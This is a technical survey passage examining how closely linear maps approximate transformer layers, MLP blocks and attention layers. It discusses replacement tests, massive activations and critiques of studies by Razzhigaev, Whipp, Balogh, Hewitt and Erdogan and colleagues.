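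The skip connection may also affect what the updates contain. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes an identity-aligned correlation between the first and last weight matrices of each residual block. A 24-layer ResNet showed this pattern only when it had skip connections. The proposed explanation is that the skip connection already carries the input forward, so the block learns only a correction to it, and training therefore adjusts the two matrices together. Shuffling the gradients between blocks weakened the pattern by 68%, which fits this explanation, although the paper presents the explanation as plausible rather than proven. If it is right, part of a typical update may rescale the layer's input, and a linear map would capture that part well.

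Small changes at each layer still add up. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* compares intermediate states with the embeddings of the categories used in its reasoning task, and finds that the cosine similarity between them falls across the layers. Predicting that the state stays the same can therefore be accurate over one layer but inaccurate over twenty.

Balogh points out that a layer can be nearly linear even if its MLP block is highly nonlinear, as long as the block's output is small compared with the residual stream. Not every layer makes such a small change, so he finds that this explanation fits the middle layers and not the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, where replacing the MLP block with a linear map ruined the model's predictions.

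### Does training make layers more or less linear?

Razzhigaev and colleagues concluded that pretraining makes layers more nonlinear and that fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) partly reverses this, but they measured the two trends differently.

The decline during pretraining is in the full-state score, which, by the formula above, can fall because the updates become less linear, because they grow relative to the stream, or both. A network that learns to make larger changes at each layer would show the same decline even if its updates stayed as linear as before, so full-state scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

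The fine-tuning results concern updates alone, so the size of the updates cannot explain them. Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, from GPT-2 and OPT-125M to Llama 2 7B, on three language-understanding tasks and on reward modelling, in which a model learns to score answers according to human preferences. The linearity score rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by between 0.004 (GPT-2 on one small task) and 0.382 (OPT-1.3B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages). Some increases were uncertain, such as Llama 2 7B's gain of 0.081 on one task, with a spread of 0.070, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. The updates therefore became easier to predict linearly after fine-tuning, but without update scores from pretraining we cannot say that fine-tuning undid an earlier change.

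### A regulariser with an unexpected effect

Razzhigaev and colleagues also tried to influence linearity during pretraining. They trained small models with the Mistral architecture on simple stories and synthetic textbooks, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ × sum over layers of (1 − cos(h_i, h_{i−1}))

Here h_i is the state after layer i, and the penalty is smallest when states at adjacent layers point in the same direction. The experiments also tested a penalty, labelled MSE below, on the squared distance between adjacent states.

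| Model and penalty | Mean benchmark score | Mean story grade from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 150M, none | 41.10 | 4.86 |
| 150M, MSE, λ = 0.5 | 41.64 | 5.14 |
| 150M, MSE, λ = 2 | 40.64 | 5.17 |
| 150M, cosine, λ = 0.5 | 42.78 | 5.44 |
| 650M, none | 43.33 | 5.39 |
| 650M, cosine, λ = 0.5 | 46.06 | 6.08 |

The benchmark column shows average scores on tasks mainly from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The story column shows GPT-4's grades of the models' completions for grammar, creativity, consistency and plot. Linear probes trained on the layers of the 650M model also did better on a story-completion task when the model had been trained with the cosine penalty.

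A penalty that pulls neighbouring states together lowered linearity scores at every layer, although one would expect it to make layers look more linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the model compensates for the smaller differences between states by processing them more nonlinearly, a hypothesis they say needs more work.

According to the paper's conclusion, the decline was in the scores that exclude the layer's input. This removes most of the paradox, because an update can become smaller and less linear at the same time. If the update in the ReLU example shrank to half its size and lost its linear part completely, its own score would drop from 0.73 to zero, but the score for the full state would still be 0.997.

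The benchmark gains are weaker evidence than they appear from the averages. Without the penalty, the 650M model scored 51.3% and 51.1% on two of the two-choice tasks, where guessing gives about 50%. Nearly a third of its average gain came from BoolQ, where its score rose from 48.5% to 57.5%, and two of the ten measures fell. The tables don't show how much scores varied between training runs. Even if the improvement is real, the penalty changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show that lower linearity caused the improvement.

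### Which tokens fit badly?

An average of 0.99 can hide a few large errors. At some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of errors, with the matrix fitting most tokens well and a few very badly. They proposed that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing and greatly influence what the model does.

A year later, in *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between each token's actual next state and the linear prediction. They also trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's states, and used the reconstruction loss to measure how much context the token carried. Punctuation and words such as "the" carried the most context and tended to have the smallest errors in the linear fit.

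This correlation ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3 8B to 0.56 for Gemma 2 9B across the 13 models, with a median of 0.37, although the abstract calls it strong. The error doesn't adjust for the size of the token's update, so a comma could score as highly linear because the skip connection carried it through the layers almost unchanged. Common tokens also have more influence on the fitted matrix, which could make their errors smaller.

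*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* tests whether these errors affect the model's predictions. It approximates each layer with maps fitted to a token's nearest neighbours, substitutes the approximated state into the running model, and measures how much the predictions change. With maps of rank 64, tokens with larger errors usually had larger changes in prediction. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. The paper infers that the important computation is concentrated in what the maps miss. The correlations show that a small error isn't necessarily noise, but they don't establish this stronger claim, because larger errors of almost any kind would tend to change the predictions more.

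### Does the architecture justify linear tools?

Some researchers argue from the architecture that linear tools are appropriate, because layers write to the residual stream by adding vectors and addition is linear. They apply this argument to steering vectors and to the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer to get a provisional prediction. John Hewitt, who devised the control tasks for probes with Liang, rejects the argument in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking "linear with respect to what?"

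A late state is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so it is linear in those contributions. Hewitt agrees with this but thinks it's of little use. If a researcher adds a vector v to the state at one layer, the later states won't shift by v, or by some simple function of v, because every subsequent layer computes its contribution from an altered state. Activation functions and normalisation make those contributions change nonlinearly, and attention also brings in information from other tokens.

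The layer y = x + 0.2 ReLU(x) outputs a sum, but the effect of adding 3 to x depends on the starting value of x. If x is −1, the output moves from −1 to 2.4, a shift of 3.4. If x is 1, the output moves from 1.2 to 4.8, a shift of 3.6.

Hewitt also observes that the current state of a network without skip connections can be written as the same kind of sum, with a weight of one on the latest layer's output and zero on all earlier outputs. If being a weighted sum of layer outputs made a transformer linear in any useful sense, every feed-forward network would be linear too.

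Hewitt argues that reading from the stream through one matrix and writing to it through another doesn't make a block linear, since an MLP block can compute something quite complicated after the first matrix multiplication. He also denies that the block's output is linear in its hidden activations, because he places a normalisation step after the final matrix. Many models instead normalise before the block, so their block outputs are exactly linear in the hidden activations. But those activations still depend nonlinearly on the block's input, so the block as a whole is nonlinear, as Hewitt argues.

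He concedes that adding vectors to the residual stream does change high-level behaviour in useful ways, at least approximately. He suggests that skip connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow, and that this may be why such interventions work as well as they do. He advises judging each method by its results, for example by whether steering works better than prompting, rather than citing the architecture as evidence that it works.

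This criticism mostly doesn't apply to least-squares fits, because they don't assume that a layer is linear. They measure how well a linear map approximates the layer on a particular sample of text, and the fit can be poor. Hewitt's argument is no reason to doubt a properly measured score of 0.99. It does apply when someone uses that score to justify an intervention, because an intervention can produce states unlike any in the sample, and because much of the score may come from copying.

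The same layer shows how a linear fit can predict the output closely but the layer's own contribution poorly. Its best-fitting line has a slope of 1.1, so the fit predicts that adding 3 to the input x will shift the output by 3.3. The true shift is 3.0 if x starts at −4, 3.4 if it starts at −1 and 3.6 if it starts at 1, so the prediction is within 10% in all three cases. But the skip connection alone contributes 3 to each shift. The fit predicts that the layer's own contribution will change by 0.3, when it actually changes by 0, 0.4 or 0.6.

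## How linear is each MLP block once the skip connection is removed?

The skip connection carries the input around the MLP block, so a linear fit to the block's own output can't score well just by copying the input. In a preprint, Whipp fits a linear approximation to every MLP block in three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m). The scores vary greatly, often between neighbouring blocks.

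All three models have 12 blocks and 768-dimensional vectors. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU activation function, while llama-160m uses SwiGLU, a gated design. Whipp ran each model on Wikipedia text in windows of 128 tokens, recorded about 15,000 pairs of input and output vectors per block, and solved the least-squares problem exactly. The table gives the held-out variance explained, with blocks numbered from 0.

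| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The linear fit for GPT-2 peaks at block 2, falls to 0.22 at block 8 and then partly recovers. For Pythia-160m, it dips at block 1 and then mostly rises towards the end. In llama-160m, the first and last blocks and block 3 fit well, and the rest score below 0.6. No simple rule, such as early blocks being nonlinear and late ones linear, describes all three models.

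### Is linearity learned?

Whipp concludes that linearity is learned, not set by the architecture. The main evidence comes from GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same width, depth and activation function but different scores. Block 1 scores 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia-160m, while block 8 scores 0.22 in GPT-2 and 0.82 in Pythia-160m. The activation function alone therefore can't determine the score.

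The two models differ in other parts of their architecture. GPT-2 runs attention first and passes the result to the MLP block, whereas Pythia runs both at once on the same input. They also encode token positions differently. Balogh found that replacing Pythia's MLP blocks degraded the model more than replacing GPT-2's, and thinks these differences are the likely explanation, because an MLP block that can't use the layer's attention result has to do more of the computation itself. Neither study varied one factor at a time. A cleaner test would train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and compare the profiles.

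The variation within each model seems to be better evidence for Whipp's view. GPT-2's twelve blocks have the same design, yet their scores range from 0.22 to 0.996. The differences must come from their weights and inputs, which training shapes. But a block's position is also part of the architecture and may influence what the block learns.

### Two kinds of high score

R² for a whole vector weights each coordinate by its variance, so Whipp also reports the median R² over the 768 output coordinates, which the paper calls per-feature R², and an effective rank computed by reduced-rank regression.

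Reduced-rank regression finds the matrix with the smallest squared error among those of rank k or less. It takes the predictions of the ordinary linear fit, finds the k directions along which they vary most, and discards the rest of each prediction. The fit error is uncorrelated with the predictions, so discarding part of them adds that part's variance to the mean squared error. Whipp defines effective rank as the smallest k that keeps 90% of the full fit's R². On the data used for the fit, this is the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variance in the predictions. Whipp does not use the singular values of the fitted matrix because a few coordinates with very large values dominate them.

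Suppose one output coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and a linear map predicts it perfectly, while the other 767 each have a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1. The overall R² is then (10,000 + 76.7) / 10,767, or 0.94, although the map fits almost every coordinate badly. The median R² is 0.1 and the effective rank is 1.

Some real blocks look much like this:

| Block | R² | Median R² per coordinate | Effective rank |
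|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

In GPT-2's block 2, the linear fit predicts one direction very well and little else. If the other coordinates resemble the median one, they account for only about 0.5% of the output's variance. Pythia-160m's block 0 has a lower overall score but is linear much more broadly, since the fit works for most coordinates and uses hundreds of directions.

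Whipp treats these as two structurally opposite kinds of linearity. The values in the table appear to form a range instead, because block 11 of Pythia-160m has an effective rank of only 4, yet its median coordinate fits as well as block 0's.

### Where does the dominant direction come from?

Whipp links the rank-1 blocks to outlier features, which are coordinates with large values for many tokens. Massive activations seem a likelier cause, at least in GPT-2. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as single values around a thousand or more times larger than the typical value, occurring at very few tokens. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. Sun and colleagues compared massive activations with outlier features in two Llama 2 models and found that the two never shared a coordinate.

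Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one direction accounts for 96.7% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2's residual stream. When they excluded first tokens, the leading direction accounted for only 3.9%. Among GPT-2's earlier MLP blocks, blocks 2 and 0 write most strongly along the dominant direction. In Pythia-160m, blocks 3 and 0 write most strongly along it, and the leading direction's share of the variance rises from 59% after layer 2 to 93% after layer 3. GPT-2's block 2 and Pythia-160m's block 3 are both rank-1 blocks in Whipp's study.

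This would explain GPT-2's score of 0.996. A sample of 15,000 tokens in windows of 128 contains about 117 first tokens. If the block's output is enormous and nearly constant for those tokens, a linear map can explain almost all the variance just by separating them from the rest. Refitting the block without first tokens would test this, but Whipp does not report doing so. Pythia-160m needs a further explanation, because leaving out first tokens only lowers the leading direction's share from 92.4% to 88.2%.

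Delisle and Tan also measured three copies of Pythia-160m with random weights, in which the leading direction never held more than about 5% of the variance. Training therefore creates the concentration, which supports Whipp's claim for this kind of linearity. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) identifies similar layers in newer models, one in Qwen2.5-3B and two in Gemma-3-4B, where a single direction accounts for most of the covariance.

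### What does the linear fit leave out?

A linear map cannot represent products of inputs, as the example of x² showed. Whipp tested whether a few such products could account for the fit error. Whipp kept the linear fit fixed and trained an additional bilinear term of rank 16, which multiplies weighted sums of the inputs together. Training stopped when the held-out score no longer improved.

The median gain in R² across the 36 blocks was under 0.01, and the largest was 0.126, in Pythia-160m's block 2. The gain was almost uncorrelated with a block's fit error (correlation 0.004). In llama-160m, for example, the fit left 61% of the variance unexplained in block 4 and 53% in block 1, but R² rose by 0.004 in block 4 and 0.078 in block 1.

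This makes it unlikely that a few products explain most of the fit error, but a large number of them still could. If GPT-2's activation function squared its input, each block would be exactly quadratic, but its output would combine 3,072 squares, one per hidden unit. A term of rank 16 might capture very little of that. Whipp acknowledges that a higher rank might recover more, and describes what remains as "higher-order or distributed".

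Belrose and Rigg got a very different result with complete quadratic fits, which explained over 95% of the variance in small networks trained on handwritten digits. They left transformers to future work. At a width of 768, a complete quadratic has about 295,000 distinct products for each output coordinate, and 15,000 tokens are far too few to estimate their coefficients without further assumptions.

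Whipp also trained a small network with one hidden layer of 768 units, a quarter of the width of the original hidden layer in GPT-2. This raised R² from 0.736 to 0.768 on GPT-2's block 10 and from 0.402 to 0.483 on llama-160m's block 1. Replacing the network's linear steps with bilinear ones made almost no further difference. So a modest amount of ordinary nonlinearity doesn't recover most of the missing variance either.

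### Good fits that ruin the predictions

Whipp put each linear fit into the running model and measured the rise in perplexity. These are some of the results:

| Block | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
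| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The original perplexity of llama-160m was about 41. Replacing block 0 nearly tripled it, even though the fit explained 96% of the variance. Replacing block 10, which had a much worse fit, raised it far less. The pattern also held on *Moby-Dick*, where replacing llama-160m's block 0 raised perplexity by 72 points.

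Adding the bilinear term to the fit for llama-160m's block 0 raised R² by only 0.002 but reduced the degradation from 76 points to 43. For block 3, the degradation fell from 40 points to 12. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the MLP blocks that produce massive activations as quadratic amplifiers of a particular input direction. A bilinear term could reproduce such an amplifier better than a linear map, which may explain these improvements, but nobody seems to have tested this on llama-160m.

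Other work on GPT-2 confirms that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that changing the final layer's state along its eight highest-variance directions moved the output a fifth as much as changing it along random ones. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of GPT-2's block 2, and perplexity stayed at about 50. Doing the same to Pythia-160m's block 3 raised perplexity from 53 to 115.

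This casts doubt on Whipp's explanation that replacing GPT-2's block 2 does little harm to performance because its highest-variance direction is linear. If the model can do without that direction, predicting it accurately probably isn't what preserves performance. The paper's table also lists the 0.77-point performance penalty quoted for block 2 under block 1.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* found that, within a layer, tokens with larger fit errors usually had larger changes in prediction. This need not conflict with Whipp's results, which compare blocks with each other. The correlation also fell to 0.06 in the group with the largest errors.

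Fine-tuning can make a replacement look better than it is. After 200 training steps on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 with a linear replacement for block 1 had a perplexity 6.9 points below the original model's. Whipp then gave the original block the same training, and perplexity fell by 20.7 points. The improvement came from adapting to Wikipedia, and the linear map benefited less than the full block.

### How reliable is a single score?

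The fitting method can greatly change the score. For GPT-2's block 1, a linear map reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps of gradient training, while the exact solution reached 0.95. Whipp estimates that gradient training would need about 50,000 steps to converge.

Even exact solutions vary in their scores. GPT-2's block 10 scores 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with more tokens and 0.43 in cross-validation. Whipp attributes the difference between the first two to sampling, but the cross-validation must have used different data or a different procedure from the survey. Its five fold scores have a standard deviation of 0.062, so none can be more than 0.124 from their mean, and no fold can have scored above 0.56. With the same tokens and procedure, one fold would have been the survey's held-out fifth and scored 0.67.

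The profiles as a whole are more stable, since they matched closely across different types of text. The difference between GPT-2's blocks 2 and 8 is far larger than this uncertainty. The rise in linearity in GPT-2's later blocks is less certain, because block 10's score could be 0.67, well above block 5's 0.40, or 0.43, about the same as block 5's.

### Larger models

Whipp also fitted two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 2,048-dimensional vectors. The linear fits explained only 4% to 7% of the variance. The median R² across coordinates was negative in both blocks (−0.02 and −0.21), so for at least half the coordinates, the fit predicted held-out data worse than the mean did. Yet replacing a block raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8.

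Whipp mentions no ridge penalty, so overfitting may explain part of the low scores. If the fit used 12,000 tokens, as in the main survey, to estimate 2,049 coefficients per coordinate, noise in the coefficients would add about 20% to the error. A coordinate with no linear relation to the input would then score about −0.2. Under the same assumptions, the best linear map might explain 10% to 25% of the variance, which is still low. But two blocks are too few to show that larger models are less linear, and Whipp treats the result as directional only.

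*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a company preprint, fitted linear maps to whole-layer updates, including attention as well as the MLP block, in the larger Mistral 7B. R² rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.58 at layer 15 and 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 at every depth, very unlike Whipp's profile. But the measures differ. Salfati didn't subtract the mean, which can inflate a score, and apparently scored the fits on the same 8,192 tokens used to compute them, only two tokens per coefficient for Mistral's 4,096-dimensional vectors. The ridge penalty may also have contributed to Mistral's rise with depth, because a fixed penalty restricts a fit more when the inputs are small, and residual stream vectors usually grow from layer to layer.

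No one seems to have independently replicated Whipp's R² profiles yet. The closest comparison is with Balogh's perplexity measurements on Pythia-160m. For block 2 the two tests agree well, with a rise of roughly 53 points in Balogh's and 56 in Whipp's. For block 0 the figures are about 8 and 52, a gap that neither paper explains.

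## What happens when a layer is replaced by its linear approximation?

In a replacement test, a researcher substitutes the linear map for a block in the running model and measures how much worse the predictions become. Whipp found with llama-160m that a map explaining 96% of a block's variance can still make predictions much worse. Conversely, if a block contributes little to the predictions, even a bad approximation will barely worsen them, so a small effect doesn't by itself show that the block is linear.

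### The cost of replacing one MLP block

Balogh ran the test on six models with between 162 million and 2.8 billion parameters, replacing one MLP block at a time and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text held out from the fit. The study covered every block of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, all but the first block of GPT-2 Medium, and five or six blocks of each smaller Pythia model. The table gives the rise in perplexity, with blocks numbered from 0.

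| Model | Cheapest block | Rise | Most expensive block | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 5 | 0.4% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

A 1.6% rise in perplexity adds 0.016 to the average loss per token. A 513% rise adds 1.8 and raises Pythia-2.8B's perplexity from 17.7 to about 109.

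The blocks that can be replaced with little damage are mostly in the middle. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of blocks 2 to 15 worsens performance by between 1.6% and 2.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the drop is less than 4% for each of blocks 7 to 15, but it is large for the first three and last four blocks. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers for which the drop is under 4%, but the results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support this. The study skipped some blocks, and replacing one of those may do less damage.

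Replacing the first block degrades the four Pythia models by 16.9%, 9.5%, 27.1% and 513%, from smallest to largest, but degrades GPT-2 Large by only 1.8%. Balogh doesn't report R² for each block, so we can't tell whether the linear map fitted Pythia-2.8B's first block badly or the model was very sensitive to a small error.

### Letting a gate choose

The increase in loss varies widely between tokens. At block 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by only 0.003 for the median token, but by 0.45 or more for one token in twenty. If a simple rule could identify those tokens in advance, the model could use the full MLP block for them and the linear map for the rest.

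Balogh trained a gate to choose between the block and its linear map for each token. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the block's input vector. For training, Balogh computed each token's loss with the block and with the map, then labelled the half of the tokens whose loss increased least under the map as suitable for it. Gates with a small hidden layer were not consistently better. In the GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

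However, the gates identified individual tokens poorly. Their AUC, the probability that a gate ranks a randomly chosen suitable token above a randomly chosen unsuitable one, was between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.50. Balogh attributes the small drop in performance to the skewed distribution, since a gate only has to exclude the few tokens with large increases.

The replacement also does little damage even without a gate. If using the linear map for every token worsens performance by 2%, using it for a random 40% of tokens should worsen it by roughly 0.8%. Balogh doesn't compare the gates with random routing, so it is hard to know how much the gates limit the drop in performance.

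The paper also describes a test with gates switched on at all 23 blocks of GPT-2 Medium. It reports that the gates would send an average of 39.9% of tokens through the linear maps and estimates that this would cut the model's computation by 21%, but it gives no perplexity for the combined model. Another experiment suggests that the perplexity increases from replacing single blocks understate the effect of replacing many together. Replacing blocks 4 to 15 at once raised perplexity by 246% before any fine-tuning, whereas the individual increases would compound to 34% at most.

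### Which tokens need the nonlinearity?

After further testing, Balogh rejected a simple interpretation of the gates based on whether a token is a function word, such as "the" or "of". The gates' weights did correlate with this property in GPT-2 Medium, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.62. But thirteen features of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and position, together explained only 0.2% to 1.3% of the variance in the loss increase at the three blocks tested.

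A more direct test used a list of 221 tokens that seemed to need the full block. At block 12, the linear map had raised the loss on each of them by more than 0.05 on average, over at least ten occurrences. Balogh then looked for the same tokens in other texts:

| Text | Tokens found | Still above 0.05 | Correlation with the original increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 47 | 0.041 |
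| LAMBADA (passages of fiction) | 100 | 22 | −0.062 |

For 40 of the 149 tokens found in other Wikipedia articles, the linear map now gave a lower loss than the full block, so a lookup table of difficult tokens would be useless on new text.

The test may still understate how much the token matters. An average over ten occurrences is very noisy when one occurrence in twenty can raise the loss by 0.45. A single such occurrence adds 0.045 to the average, which is almost enough to put the token on the list, so some tokens probably got there by chance.

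Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends entirely on context. The paper compares gates that received the token's embedding with gates that received the context, meaning everything else in the block's input. At block 23, the context gate had an AUC of 0.605 and the embedding gate 0.567. But at block 12 the values were 0.575 and 0.568, and a gate that used only the token's type scored 0.579, the same as the gate with the full input. The context vector may also contain information about the token itself. The results show that the need for nonlinearity is hard to predict from any of these inputs, but they don't establish that context alone determines it.

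### Are some nonlinear blocks harmful?

Balogh goes further and claims that some of GPT-2 Medium's MLP blocks were "actively harmful". As part of the evidence, Balogh reports that perplexity with the best gate was slightly lower than in the original model at 4 of 23 blocks, and attributes this to overfitting in the MLP blocks. The largest improvement was 0.10%, or 0.001 in average loss, on an evaluation set of 12,000 tokens. Each block's result was also the best of four gate designs, and the gates were trained using losses on Wikipedia text, so chance or slight adaptation to Wikipedia could explain the improvements.

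The main argument comes from fine-tuning. Balogh replaced blocks 10 to 13 with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia. Perplexity fell to 10.2% below the original model's. That looks like strong evidence against the four blocks until we compare it with the original model after fine-tuning:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
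| Four linear maps, no fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four linear maps, 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Four linear maps, further training | −13.5% |
| Original blocks, fine-tuned | −14.8% |
| Linear maps and original blocks, combined by gates | −17.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model more than either purely linear version did, so the model performed better with its nonlinear blocks. Whipp found a similar result in GPT-2 when comparing a fine-tuned linear map with an equally fine-tuned original block.

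The gated version did beat ordinary fine-tuning. After the first 2,000 steps, Balogh froze everything except a new set of gates and trained these for 3,000 more steps to mix the outputs of the linear map and the MLP block. On average, the gates gave the linear map about 64% of the weight. But this model still contains the four nonlinear blocks, and it adds about four million parameters in the linear maps and 262,000 in the gates. The result shows that a mixture can work better than the block alone, but not that the block does harm. Balogh reports no repeated training runs, so part of the 2.5-point advantage may be chance.

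Before any fine-tuning, the four linear maps raised perplexity by 36.7% on LAMBADA, about twice as much as on Wikipedia. During fine-tuning, the increase fell to 23.7% after 200 steps, then rose to 38.6% by the end. Balogh attributes the degradation to the specialised training data, not to linearisation. But most of it was present before training began, so the maps and the training data probably both contributed.

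### Linearity or redundancy?

Two controls would help distinguish a linear block from a redundant one. A researcher can delete the block, so that its output is zero, or replace its output with the average output over many tokens. The average is a very simple linear map whose matrix is all zeros, leaving only an offset. If using the average worsens the model's performance by 2.2% and using the best linear map worsens it by 2%, the matrix contributes almost nothing and the block is not very important on that text. If the figures are 50% and 2%, the matrix reproduces something the model depends on.

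Balogh reports neither control. The closest available evidence on GPT-2 Medium is in *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), which deleted whole layers, including attention. Skipping one layer raised perplexity by about 5% to 6%, skipping two by 11.8% and skipping three by 22.3%. Garcia chose layers that seemed redundant and used a different evaluation from Balogh's, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, an increase of about 2% from linearising an MLP block is less impressive when deleting an entire layer adds only 5% or 6%.

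Garcia also replaced one layer's weights with another layer's and measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The average was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs of adjacent layers, and 0.036 for layers 4 and 5. Because a neighbouring layer is just as nonlinear as the one it replaces, these results suggest that the middle of GPT-2 Medium tolerates many kinds of substitute, and a linear map may be only one of them.

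### Replacing attention

Attention layers allow a better-controlled comparison. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaces attention layers with a least-squares linear map that predicts each token's attention output from that token's own input vector. This map cannot move information between tokens. If the replacement barely reduces the model's performance, the model can do without whatever that attention layer would have brought in from other tokens, beyond what the token's own vector already predicts.

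To decide which layers to replace, Erdogan and colleagues use canonical correlation analysis. It finds one direction in the input and one in the output along which the two are most strongly correlated, then another pair uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix

Cov(y)^(−1/2) Cov(y, h) Cov(h)^(−1/2)

When the input and output have the same number of coordinates, as they do here, the share of variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained satisfies

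1 − R² ≤ Σ (1 − ρᵢ²)

The proof passes through an exact formula that is more informative:

1 − R² = Σ wᵢ (1 − ρᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is the share of the output's variance along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, so the weights add up to 1. The bound replaces every weight with 1. If all the correlations in a layer with 4,096 coordinates are 0.9, the fit leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, while the bound is about 778. The unexplained share cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless as a guarantee in this case. It can still rank layers, although it counts a direction with almost no variance as heavily as the one with the most variance.

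Erdogan and colleagues fit the map to the attention output alone, but they calculate the correlations after adding the layer's input to its output. A layer can therefore rank well just because its update is small, as with the linearity scores that include the skip connection. The ranking is very close to that of DROP, an earlier method that deletes attention layers whose output state resembles their input state. Both methods choose the same 12 layers in Mistral-7B, all between 20 and 31, and they agree on 11 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

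This overlap makes DROP an almost ideal deletion control, because the two methods do different things to nearly the same layers. Erdogan and colleagues fitted their maps to 256 samples of web text from the C4 dataset and did no fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, in per cent:

| Model | Attention layers changed | Original | Deleted | Linear map |
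|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 of 32 | 70.2 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32 of 80 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48 of 80 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
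| Llama-3.1-70B | 54 of 80 | 76.0 | 48.3 | 65.4 |

The standard errors are about 0.4 points. Deleting a quarter of the attention layers in the two smaller models, or 40% in the largest, works almost as well as replacing them with linear maps. These layers were therefore mostly unnecessary for these benchmarks. Someone who tested only the linear maps would have seen nearly perfect accuracy and might have concluded that the layers were linear.

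When more layers are changed, deleting them lowers accuracy much more, and replacing them with linear maps does clearly better. For 12 or 16 layers in the smaller models, the maps recover between a third and a half of the accuracy lost through deletion. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they recover only about a sixth of the loss at 48 layers but more than 60% at 54. The maps therefore reproduce something useful, but some of the benefit could come from the offset alone, because Erdogan and colleagues don't test replacing a layer with its average output.

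Whole transformer layers are much harder to replace with linear maps than attention alone. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 59.4% when eight whole layers were replaced, compared with 70.0% when only the attention in eight layers was replaced. Deleting eight whole layers gave 56.2%.

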